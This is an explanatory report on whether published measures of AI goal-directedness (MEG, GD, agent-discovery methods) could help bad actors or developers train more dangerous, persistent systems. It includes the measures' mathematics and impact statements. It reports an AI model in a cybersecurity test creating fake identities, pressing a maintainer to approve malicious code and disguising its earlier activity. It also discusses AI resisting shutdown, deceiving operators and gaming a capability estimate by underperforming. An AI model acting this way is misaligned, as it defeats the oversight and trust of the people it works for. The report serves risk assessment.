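# Could research on measuring agency help bad actors build more dangerous AI? The evidence and the practice of assessing dual-use research

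## The concern, and the concepts needed to weigh it

Some researchers try to measure how strongly an AI system pursues goals. An agency measure is any procedure that scores or detects this from the system's behaviour or internal workings. Safety is a main reason for building one. Many accounts of how AI could do great harm involve a system that strongly pursues a goal, and with a reliable measure, developers, auditors and governments could notice such a system early.

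A score that measures agency can also serve as a training target. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise a quantity chosen by whoever runs the training. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) write that developers could use a measure of goal-directedness "to either climb", for greater autonomy, or "to monitor", for safety. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raised the possibility that bad actors could build more dangerous systems by optimising for such a score, but judged the added risk small. This report examines whether that judgement holds for their measure and for others like it.

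A governance tool could also help someone build a more dangerous system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that assigns an AI system levels of intent-like behaviour, which also serve as thresholds for risk management. On the scale for purpose, a level 0 system is purely reactive, a level 1 system can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and a level 2 system keeps to a goal within one context or over a short horizon. A risk manager would be more careful with a system at a higher level, but someone who wants a system that nobody can talk out of its task could use the same levels as training milestones.

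### Agency and goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse that starts in the middle, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. If the mouse can tell where the cheese is and always goes to it, an observer who assumes it is after the cheese will predict every move, while an observer without that assumption will guess right half the time. If the mouse goes to the cheese four times in five, the assumption still helps, but less. If the mouse always turns left, the assumption does not help predict its moves.

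The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict it. On this view, goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is aimed at a goal, and agency is the capacity to act in ways best explained by goals. Neither definition depends on whether the system is conscious. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal.

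Everitt co-wrote both papers. In the later one, he and his co-authors object that such scores mix up ability with the use of ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell will often turn the wrong way and score low, even if it is doing everything it can. Their alternative, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), takes the improvement over random action that a model's capabilities make possible and measures what share of it the model achieves. They tested language models in a toy world of blocks. Most models estimate a block's height fairly well from noisy measurements when that is the whole task. When the estimate is only the first step towards building a tower, every model takes fewer measurements, and most then build a worse tower than they could have. In one log, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then built a tower based on one measurement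 of each.

This result matters for the misuse question because it means that many of the models Everitt and colleagues tested did not fully use their abilities. Someone who trained such a model to do so might get more out of it without making it any more capable. Everitt and colleagues left this kind of training, for goal-directedness, to future work.

Writers disagree about what else agency requires, and Fourie (2026) surveys their positions in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. The standard view in philosophy is that an agent needs mental states such as beliefs and desires. Other philosophers treat agency as a matter of degree, or as a profile of traits such as autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Enactivists ground agency in the organisation of living things, and two of them conclude that current language models are not agents.

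*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the account of agency most useful for thinking about risk. It names three components of agency, which are goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). Each is a matter of degree. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and still have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers.

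If that claim is right, a bad actor who already has a capable model with internet access lacks only goal-directedness, and a recipe for it would be useful. But according to the same paper, a language model trained only to predict text will behave in a goal-directed way if someone writes the goal into its input and connects its output to other software. Goal-directedness may therefore already be easy to add, which would make the recipe less useful.

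### Why goal-directed systems figure in accounts of AI risk

An AI system could be dangerous without being malicious. Some subgoals, known as instrumental goals, help with almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, acquiring resources, and gaining control over one's surroundings. A sufficiently capable system that pursues a harmless aim strongly enough may therefore resist shutdown or deceive its operators to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues add that much of ordinary ethics depends on partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud, and a system fully devoted to making money has no reason to respect that limit.

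Fourie recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about how Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, behaved during a cybersecurity test. The model researched the human maintainers it had to get past, created several fake identities, tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which seems right. It shows that such behaviour occurs, but not that a system with a higher MEG or GD score would do it more often. The experiments on the two measures did not test that, and took place in a small grid with a cliff and in a world of at most fifteen blocks.

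There is disagreement about how close the larger danger is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports growing evidence of capabilities that undermine human control, but judges them insufficient for a full loss of control. It also notes that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

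### Weapons, AI systems and published knowledge

Discussions of AI misuse often run together three kinds of help that a bad actor might get.

Much of the public debate is about how AI systems can help people make weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that AI's growing ability at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. This risk has little to do with goal-directedness, because a chatbot that answers questions well is enough to create it.

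An AI system can also help someone build a more dangerous AI. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen with their own proposal, a "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. A user could build an agent from it by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, having other software carry out the answer, and feeding back the result. A coding assistant that sets up a harmful training run would be a simpler example.

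A published definition, algorithm or code repository can also help someone build a more dangerous AI, and the concern about agency measures is of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues published their algorithms with a notebook that lets anyone run them on small problems, and Everitt and colleagues released their whole evaluation framework.

AI assistants can make a paper on measuring agency more or less useful to a bad actor. An assistant that can turn the paper into working code lets a reader train a model on the measure sooner, but the paper matters less if an assistant could devise a similar measure without it. Findings about weapons carry over less well, since an experiment on how much a chatbot helps a novice plan laboratory work does not directly show how much a formula helps someone who trains models.

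### Dual-use research, counterfactual risk and uplift

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Calling research dual-use does little to establish how dangerous it is, since the term covers both a faster training algorithm and a good textbook on machine learning.

What matters for a decision to publish is the counterfactual risk, also called marginal risk: the risk that a publication adds to what would exist without it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term for the release of AI models, and the same reasoning applies to papers:

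counterfactual risk = expected harm if the work is published − expected harm if it is not

Publishing a measure lowers the expected harm if it helps auditors catch more dangerous systems than it helps anyone build. Estimating the harm expected without publication also needs care, because an unpublished idea rarely stays unknown. MacDermott and colleagues note in a footnote that related work by Xu and Rivera appeared after their own paper had been accepted, so at least part of the idea would have become public within the year even without the first paper.

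Uplift is the measured gain in someone's ability to do a task when they get a tool or a piece of knowledge. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the tool with people who have only a baseline, such as ordinary internet access. To test an agency measure, researchers would give two teams the same model, computing power and harmless stand-in for a harmful goal, but give only one team the measure. Even a large difference between the teams would not be enough to show a large risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how much damage they could do.

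### Bad actors and ordinary developers

A bad actor is a person, group or state that intends harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several reasons people might direct an AI to undermine human control. They may be malicious, believe that humans ought to have less control over AI, or grow attached to AI systems and want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. The report says it is highly uncertain how common these motives are. Someone who frees an AI out of affection does not intend harm, and so is not a bad actor by this definition, but could do the same damage.

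An ordinary developer differs from a bad actor but may train for the same score, because customers pay for agents that finish the job. Everitt and colleagues discuss the risk of their metric with developers in mind, and Bengio and colleagues argue that commercial and military competition already selects for more agentic systems. A developer has the staff, models and computing power, and no need to hide. A developer can also be sued, regulated or persuaded, and usually has reasons to stop when something goes wrong. Evidence that companies would train on a published measure is therefore evidence of a real danger, but not evidence that the measure helps bad actors.

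### From publication to harm

For a published agency measure to cause harm through a bad actor, five things have to be true:

1. A bad actor learns of the measure.
2. They can compute it for the kind of system they have.
3. Optimising it gives them something that other methods do not.
4. They have a model and the computing power to train it.
5. They cause harm that would not otherwise have occurred.

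Publication meets the first condition for anyone who looks for the research. The second is harder to meet than it sounds. Computing MEG requires running different policies (rules for choosing actions) in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, which language model agents are unlikely to meet. For the third, the obvious alternative is to reward a model directly for the harmful goal, without measuring goal-directedness. The fourth has become easier to meet because models with freely downloadable parameters are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to Casper and colleagues. The fifth repeats the counterfactual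 test.

The chance that the whole chain holds is the chance of the first link, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of five links had a 50 per cent chance, the total would be about 3 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, and it can mislead, because any event looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps. The links are also not independent, since a state programme that can compute the measure probably has the computing power as well. And if fifty separate actors each had a 3 per cent chance, there would be roughly an 80 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, so an unlikely link offers protection only if it is unlikely for nearly everyone who might try.

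Several kinds of evidence bear on these links. The mathematics of the measures can show how a system trained to score higher on them would tend to behave. Impact statements, in which researchers describe the possible effects of their work on society, show what the people closest to a measure considered, though they are judging their own work. Theories of attack and defence can identify when publication favours attackers or defenders. Experiments can show whether training for a measured trait works, and how much a given tool adds to what people could already do. Records of misuse show what bad actors do with the models they have, but only in cases that someone noticed. Past decisions to withhold or delay risky work can show whether the restraint gained any time. The procedures of conferences, funders and laboratories show whether anyone asks about misuse before a paper is published.

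## What agency measures compute, and what optimising them would do

Training a system to score high on an agency measure produces whatever behaviour raises the score, which need not be dangerous. How much a bad actor would gain therefore depends on how each measure works. One approach is to change a system's circumstances and see whether it adapts. MEG measures how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does, and GD compares what the system achieves with what it could achieve.

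### Seeing whether a system adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

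In their main example, a mouse on ice stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. Someone then changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it was choosing for the sake of the cheese.

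Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, add a variable for the rule behind it, called its mechanism: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the rest fixed, and record whether the policy responds. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese.
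3. Cut the link between position and cheese, so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it eats. The mouse now ignores the ice, which means that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. Cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it. If the policy stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, the choice was a decision made for the sake of its effects.

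The result is a diagram that marks which variables are decisions and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent always acts optimally.

Some of the classifications are unexpected. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) are agents only when considered together with their training process, which adapts to a changed environment while the finished policy does not. A language model may be an exception, because it can sometimes adapt when its input describes the change.

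A yes-or-no verdict is hard to train on because it does not show whether a small adjustment was an improvement. Someone could instead train for the underlying property by rewarding a system for reaching the same goal in many environments with different rules. That would probably produce a more worrying system than one that has memorised a single maze. But this training uses a reward and a supply of varied environments, and the procedure for discovering agents adds only a way to check the result.

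### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MEG gives a number rather than a yes-or-no answer. To compute it, MacDermott and colleagues first choose a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system is supposed to prefer. They then model how a system with that utility function would behave, without assuming that it would be good at achieving high utility. For every level of average utility possible in the environment, they take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level, because this keeps further assumptions to a minimum.

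In the cheese example, this gives a whole range of imaginary mice, from useless to perfect, that care about the cheese and nothing else. The score is the predictive success of the imaginary mouse that best matches the real one, minus the success of blind guessing:

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa(D)) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the real system's policy, U is the utility function, and π′ is one of the imaginary policies. D is a decision, Pa(D) is what the system observes when making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options available. π′(D | Pa(D)) is the probability that the imaginary policy gives to the action the real system took. Σ sums over all the system's decisions, E is the average over the real system's behaviour, and log is the natural logarithm.

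When there is only one decision, the imaginary policies all have the same form:

π′(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The numerator is for one action d in a situation s, and E[U | d, s] is the average utility that follows from that action. The denominator sums over every available action d′. The policy chooses at random when the rationality parameter β is 0, and picks the best action more reliably as β grows. When β is negative, it tends to pick the worst.

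Suppose the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, and that it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-matching imaginary mouse also goes there with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Because the two outcomes are 2 points apart, those odds equal exp(2β), so β is log 2. The average log probability of the imaginary mouse's predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For blind guessing, it is log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference between the two, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

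For a mouse that never misses, the best predictions are certain and their log probability is 0, so MEG is log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The β of the less reliable mouse has the same value only by coincidence. Ten two-option choices would allow a score of up to 6.9. MEG is best read as an amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal, and a longer series of decisions can supply more of it.

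Two results make the measure more useful for monitoring. A goal that the system cannot influence always scores zero. If a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An auditor worried about a distant goal can therefore look for signs of it early.

Auditors will often not know which goal to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues search a family of utility functions, such as those a neural network can express, and take the highest score they find. The search can miss the highest-scoring function, so its result is a lower bound on the family's maximum score.

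Both versions were tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it up a square. Its MEG for the true reward was 2.4 when it acted at random a tenth of the time and 0.2 when it did so half the time. The search over unknown goals gave higher values, but they also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9.

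In another experiment, every policy was optimal and only the size of the goal changed. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with a one-square goal to 16.8 with a three-square goal, because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. The search over unknown goals stayed between 32 and 36 throughout, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like a system that wanted only those. For the one-square goal, the search gave 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward, which shows that the lower bound can be loose.

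### How much of its ability a system uses

GD separates a system's ability from its use of that ability. Everitt and colleagues define it as

GD(π, c, R) = ( E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)] ) / ( max E[R(π*)] − E[R(π₀)] )

R is the return, the total reward a policy collects on the task, and E is again an average. π is the model's actual policy, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. c stands for the model's relevant capabilities, and the maximum is over every policy π* that a system with those capabilities could follow.

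In an invented example, random action earns 13 points on average, the model's abilities would allow 18, and the model earns 16. Its GD is (16 − 13) / (18 − 13) = 0.6. A weaker model that could earn at most 16, and does, has a GD of 1. A model that does worse than random action has a negative GD. A GD above 1 means the estimate of the model's abilities was too low.

The ceiling of 18 is hard to estimate because nobody can directly observe what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into subtasks. In one task, the model must build the tallest two-block tower it can, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The researchers first ask the model to estimate just one block's height, and record its errors. They then take the true heights of the blocks from the full task, add errors drawn from that record, pick the two blocks that now look tallest and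 note their true combined height. They repeat this simulation 10,000 times and use the average combined height as the ceiling. Picking two blocks at random gives the baseline.

This works only if a model uses its abilities at least as well on a small task as on a large one, and only for the goal written in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short, for example, might take few measurements and get a low GD for tower-building while pursuing brevity very effectively.

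### What training for MEG would do

MacDermott and colleagues did not train a system to raise its MEG, so the argument that follows is an inference from their definitions.

If the mouse goes to the cheese with the same probability p wherever the cheese is, its MEG is log 2 minus the entropy of its policy. Entropy here is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the mouse is. It is zero for a mouse that always does the same thing relative to the cheese, and log 2 for one that might as well toss a coin. (The formula does not cover the mouse that always turns left, whose MEG is zero.)

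| Probability of going to the cheese | Average reward | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, does not change MEG. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores the same as one that always reaches it.

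Training for MEG would therefore push the mouse further in whatever direction it already leaned. If it started by going to the cheese 45 per cent of the time, it would learn to avoid it. If it started at 50 per cent, it would learn nothing, because a tiny change in either direction makes almost no difference to the score. Ordinary reward training avoids both problems, because every increase in the chance of reaching the cheese raises the average reward by the same amount, whatever the starting point, so a bad actor who wants a particular harm would rather train on reward.

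In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed variant, which makes the score negative for any system that does worse than random. As the last column of the table shows, this gives the score a direction but also makes it rank the five mice in the same order as the reward does.

The same holds in larger problems with a known goal. MacDermott and colleagues find the best β by climbing a curve that plots predictive success against β. The curve starts at zero for every policy, because at β = 0 the imaginary policy guesses at random. Its slope at any point is the real policy's average utility minus the imaginary policy's. The real policy affects the curve only through its average utility, so two policies with the same average utility have the same MEG. MEG rises as average utility moves away from the random level in either direction. In a given environment, signed MEG for a known goal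 is therefore average reward on a different scale, and training for either would target the same policies.

Computing MEG is also an indirect way to build a system that pursues a harmful goal. At each step, the algorithm computes the policy that a system with rationality β would use to pursue the goal. When β is high enough, this policy is nearly optimal. So anyone who can run the algorithm for a harmful goal already has a policy for achieving it. This supports MacDermott and colleagues' argument that the added risk is small because bad actors can already train for harmful goals directly.

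The argument is weaker when nobody specifies the goal. Training for the highest score over a large family of utility functions would favour any behaviour that some goal predicts well, which no single reward function does. The result might be a system that strongly pursues a goal nobody chose. Such a system would be useless to someone who wants to empty bank accounts, but it might be useful to someone who wants an AI that people cannot control, and a careless developer looking for "more agency" could build one by accident. It is hard to say how dangerous the system would be, because trivial behaviour can also score well. In CliffWorld, an agent that reliably headed for the same few squares would probably get a high score.

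A measure that is easier to compute could make a more practical target for optimisation. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) write that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in real-world settings, and propose training a classifier instead. They generate some policies by choosing actions at random, some by finding nearly optimal behaviour for random rewards spread over the whole environment, and some by doing the same for "sparse" rewards, which sit in only a few places. They treat the policies for sparse rewards as the most goal-directed because these have to look further ahead. The classifier learns to tell two of these groups apart. If it gives a policy a probability P of belonging to the more goal-directed group, the policy's score is P / (1 − P), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

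Xu and Rivera also tested a version of this on LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They trained some copies of the model with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others with feedback on a single random token in each text. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even on a set of maths problems it had not seen. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary, and feedback on one token is very different from the pursuit of a goal.

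Unlike MEG, such a classifier runs quickly on a real model, so someone could train a model to trigger it. The model might learn to do that without becoming any more goal-directed. If sparse rewards produce goal-directed systems, a bad actor can more simply train with sparse rewards. A developer who rewards a model only for a correct final answer already does something similar.

### What training for GD would do

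The GD score alone also adds little beyond reward. While the estimate of a model's capabilities stays fixed, the random baseline and the ceiling stay fixed too, so GD can rise only if the return rises. In the invented example, going from 16 to 17 points raises GD from 0.6 to 0.8. Training directly on points would push in the same direction without requiring an estimate of the ceiling.

If the developer updates the capability estimate during training, the incentive gets worse, because the model can then raise its GD by doing badly on the subtasks. Suppose it does so badly on them that its estimated ceiling falls from 18 to 16, while it still earns 16 on the full task. Its GD rises to 1, though it has not improved at anything.

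The stronger reason to worry about GD is that a developer could use it to diagnose why a model falls short. Suppose two models both earn 16 points, but the first has a ceiling of 16 and the second a ceiling of 18. The developer can see from GD that the first model needs new skills, while the second is failing to use skills it already has. The subtask scores can also help locate the failure. In the tests by Everitt and colleagues, models often failed because they didn't take enough measurements. The developer could then write training tasks that reward taking enough measurements as part of a larger job, without trying to change the rest of the model.

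Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on each of their tasks, and they suggest that goal-directedness may be a general property of a model. If so, training for goal-directedness on a harmless block-building task could make a model more persistent at other tasks, including harmful ones. A bad actor whose open-weight model gives up too early on a cyberattack might want such training. This use is plausible because Everitt and colleagues themselves propose GD as a training metric that developers could optimise.

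Still, a bad actor's gain would be limited. Full use of its abilities would take the model in the example from 16 points to 18 at most, so the method offers little to someone whose model is already close to its ceiling. A low GD also helps only someone who can divide the harmful task into subtasks and score each one. Someone who has done that could reward the model for the subtasks and the whole task without ever calculating GD. The diagnosis is probably more useful to an ordinary developer with hundreds of tasks and a limited training budget.

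### Limits for auditors and for misusers

Computing MEG requires running policies in the system's environment, so a regulator who has only logs of a model's past behaviour cannot use it. Someone who trains a system by reinforcement learning has already built such an environment, so this requirement hinders them less than it hinders outside auditors.

The amount of computation needed is a problem for everyone. MacDermott and colleagues ran CliffWorld, which has 40 squares, on a laptop, but a language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10^470 different texts, and no algorithm can go through them one by one. Approximations might help, though they would give only an approximate lower bound. The number of comparisons required by the procedure in *Discovering Agents* also grows quickly, because its basic form checks every pair of variables under every setting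 of all the others. Five variables and their five mechanisms, with two settings each, can require 23,040 comparisons. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist, but these make their own assumptions.

The scores also depend on which variables someone chooses to include. If we measure a system's goal-directedness towards its own actions, and allow a rich enough family of utility functions, every system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score. A bad actor could reach that score by making a language model always choose its most likely next token, and would gain nothing by it. Conversely, a system's MEG may be low because it pursues something an auditor did not think to measure, and MacDermott and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent. Similarly, if the real goal is missing from the variables in Kenton and colleagues'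 diagrams, their procedure labels whatever leads up to it as the goal.

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that a system actually meets, so a score may not hold when circumstances change. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the environment. A system can also appear to pursue one goal while pursuing another that coincides with it. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that likes a particular corner will behave alike as long as the cheese is always in that corner.

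*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on what we can infer from an agent's past behaviour. One proof concerns how much an outcome would change if someone set a variable to one value instead of another. It constructs a model of the world that matches all the agent's observed interactions and fills in the unobserved cases with extreme values.

An invented example shows how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose a door is open half the time, and the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 when it is open and 0.4 when it is closed. Nobody has seen what would have happened on each occasion had the door been in the other position. If opening it when it was closed would have led to 0, and closing it when it was open would have led to 1, then always keeping the door open gives an average of 0.4 and always keeping it closed gives 0.7. If we swap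 the 0 and the 1, the averages are 0.9 and 0.2. The same observations therefore fit a world in which keeping the door open makes the average outcome 0.3 worse and a world in which it makes it 0.7 better. Two agents that disagreed about which world they were in could act alike for as long as they were observed, then do opposite things once they could control the door.

An auditor's reassuring score from a test environment may therefore not apply after the system is released. A bad actor who trains a system to a high score in a simulation also cannot be sure what it will pursue outside it, but may be more willing than the auditor to take that chance.

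More varied tests reduce the uncertainty. Kenton and colleagues change how actions affect the world, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that doing the same with MEG might distinguish real goals from accidental ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests in altered environments and in tasks with more than one goal, and a search for signs of goals in the model's internal representations.

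### Whether a system has one true goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think a score describes how well a system fits somebody's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at finding it, so wandering looks the same as searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse wherever it goes, we cannot tell whether the mouse was looking for it. These cases are a limited problem for MEG, which is zero whenever a system's choices make no difference to the utility. Zero seems reasonable here, though Rajcic and Søgaard reply that it only makes all behaviours equally goal-directed, and that what counts as making a difference depends on how we set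 up the model.

Their point about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it might want to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each of these goals may get a different score. In the CliffWorld results for the three-square goal, for example, the same behaviour scored 16.8 for the true reward and about twice that for a narrower goal that the search found.

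Other agents make the calculation much harder. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that choose their moves at the same moment and compete for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing, and the observer has to work out what each mouse thinks the other is thinking. Game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious restriction because AI agents increasingly deal with people and with one another.

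Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's raw parameters which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can encode the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The experiment is too small to establish that. It also used raw parameters, whereas Xu and Rivera read a model's activity as it processed text and looked for the effects of a style of training, not for a particular goal.

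Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may still be useful if their users are open about the assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Their criticism matters more for monitoring than for misuse. An auditor who wants to restrict a system because of its score needs the score to reflect something about the system that would remain true under a different choice of model. Someone who trains a system on the score can ignore the philosophical question, as long as the training produces behaviour they want.

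## What impact statements say about the risk, and how far to trust them

The people who design agency measures know them best, and most have written at least a sentence in impact statements about how others could misuse their work. These passages are short and rest on three arguments: the means to do harm already exist, the incentives already exist, and the benefit outweighs the risk.

### The statements side by side

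MacDermott and colleagues discuss societal implications in four sentences at the end of a list of limitations. In two of them, they say that a measure of goal-directedness could help researchers and companies keep better track of their systems, which matters for testing dangerous capabilities and for governance. In the other two, they say that bad actors could build more dangerous systems by optimising for the score, but judge that this adds little risk because bad actors can already train systems to pursue harmful goals.

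Everitt and colleagues worry instead that an easy metric may let developers train for goal-directedness directly, which would increase the risk. They believe that the value of a clear picture of the risk outweighs this drawback, especially as there are "plenty of incentives and opportunities" to make models more goal-directed without their work.

Xu and Rivera put their impact statement in an appendix. They write that future developers could hypothetically use the work to build more goal-directed models and so increase worst-case risks. They say they believe the benefits outweigh this, but do not explain why. Another part of the appendix, on speculative impacts, describes only benefits.

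*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does not mention misuse. In its experiments, the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B navigates small mazes, and separate networks are used to try to decode the model's estimates of its own position and its goal's position from its internal activity. The impact statement covers the scientific value of understanding goals and the danger of systems that only appear to behave well.

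Starace and Soule (2026) did withhold the training code for *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, a paper on a closely related subject. They studied how much an observer can learn about an agent's goals and values by watching what it does. They had a language model play characters in a grid world, each with one of four motivations, such as gaining wealth or staying safe, and one of nine belief systems taken from the game Dungeons & Dragons. A classifier that saw only the characters' behaviour identified the motivation almost every time, but got the belief system right only 34 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing. Starace and Soule write that knowing what monitoring misses could help people evade it as well as improve it, so they describe their method in full but have not released the code.

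| Paper | Who might cause harm | Reason for publishing anyway | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Bad actors | They can already train for harmful goals | Paper, code and a notebook |
| Everitt and colleagues | Developers | The benefit is larger, and incentives already exist | Paper and evaluation framework |
| Xu and Rivera | Future developers | The benefit is larger | Paper, with code for its two kinds of language-model training |
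| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | Nobody mentioned | None given | Paper, code and an online viewer |
| Starace and Soule | Anyone who wants to evade monitoring, including an AI agent | Better knowledge of what monitoring can guarantee | Paper, without the training code |

The statements cover different dangers. Only MacDermott and colleagues discuss people who would deliberately train a harmful system. The argument about incentives concerns developers, and it may not hold for a criminal group even if it holds for a company.

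### Whether "already possible" means "no easier"

MacDermott and colleagues give no source for their claim that bad actors can already train systems towards harmful goals. The general claim is hard to dispute, because whoever trains a system with reinforcement learning chooses the reward.

Something that is already possible can still become easier. Scribes could copy books before the printing press, but the press led to many more books.

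A paper can make a harmful system more likely to be built even if building it was already possible. Suppose 20 groups want to build such a system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success. On average, two will succeed. Then someone publishes a paper that saves them some of the work. Each group's chance rises to 12 per cent, and five more groups decide to try. On average, three groups will now succeed, so the paper has increased the expected number of successes by half.

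So the argument also needs the premise that the new method saves a bad actor little or no work. That premise is true for MEG with a known goal. As the previous section showed, anyone who can compute the score already has a policy for pursuing the goal, so someone who wants to cause a particular harm would gain nothing by using MEG. MacDermott and colleagues had the mathematics for this much stronger argument in their paper, but they did not use it in their impact statement.

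MacDermott and colleagues could have drawn another good argument from their own list of limitations, which is that a score nobody can compute for a language model is not much use for training one. This protection could disappear, because they suggest elsewhere in the paper that their approach may scale up with deep neural networks, and they hope to apply it to a network's internal states. If they succeed, the score will no longer be too hard to compute, though bad actors will still be able to train for harmful goals directly.

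The "already possible" argument is less complete when nobody specifies the goal, though the gap is probably small. MacDermott and colleagues compare optimising for goal-directedness with optimising for an actively harmful goal, which leaves out someone who has no particular harm in mind and simply wants an AI that people cannot control. This person might find a search over many possible goals attractive. But they could also pick almost any ambitious goal and train for it in the ordinary way, since staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with most such goals.

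It is wider for GD, because choosing a system's goal is different from getting the system to use all its abilities in pursuit of it. Everitt and colleagues tested a simple way to get a model to use more of its abilities. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to build the tallest two-block tower it could, and added a line to its instructions saying either to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter. The encouragement improved performance and the discouragement worsened it, especially when there were five blocks to choose from. But even the encouraged model performed far below what its abilities should have allowed.

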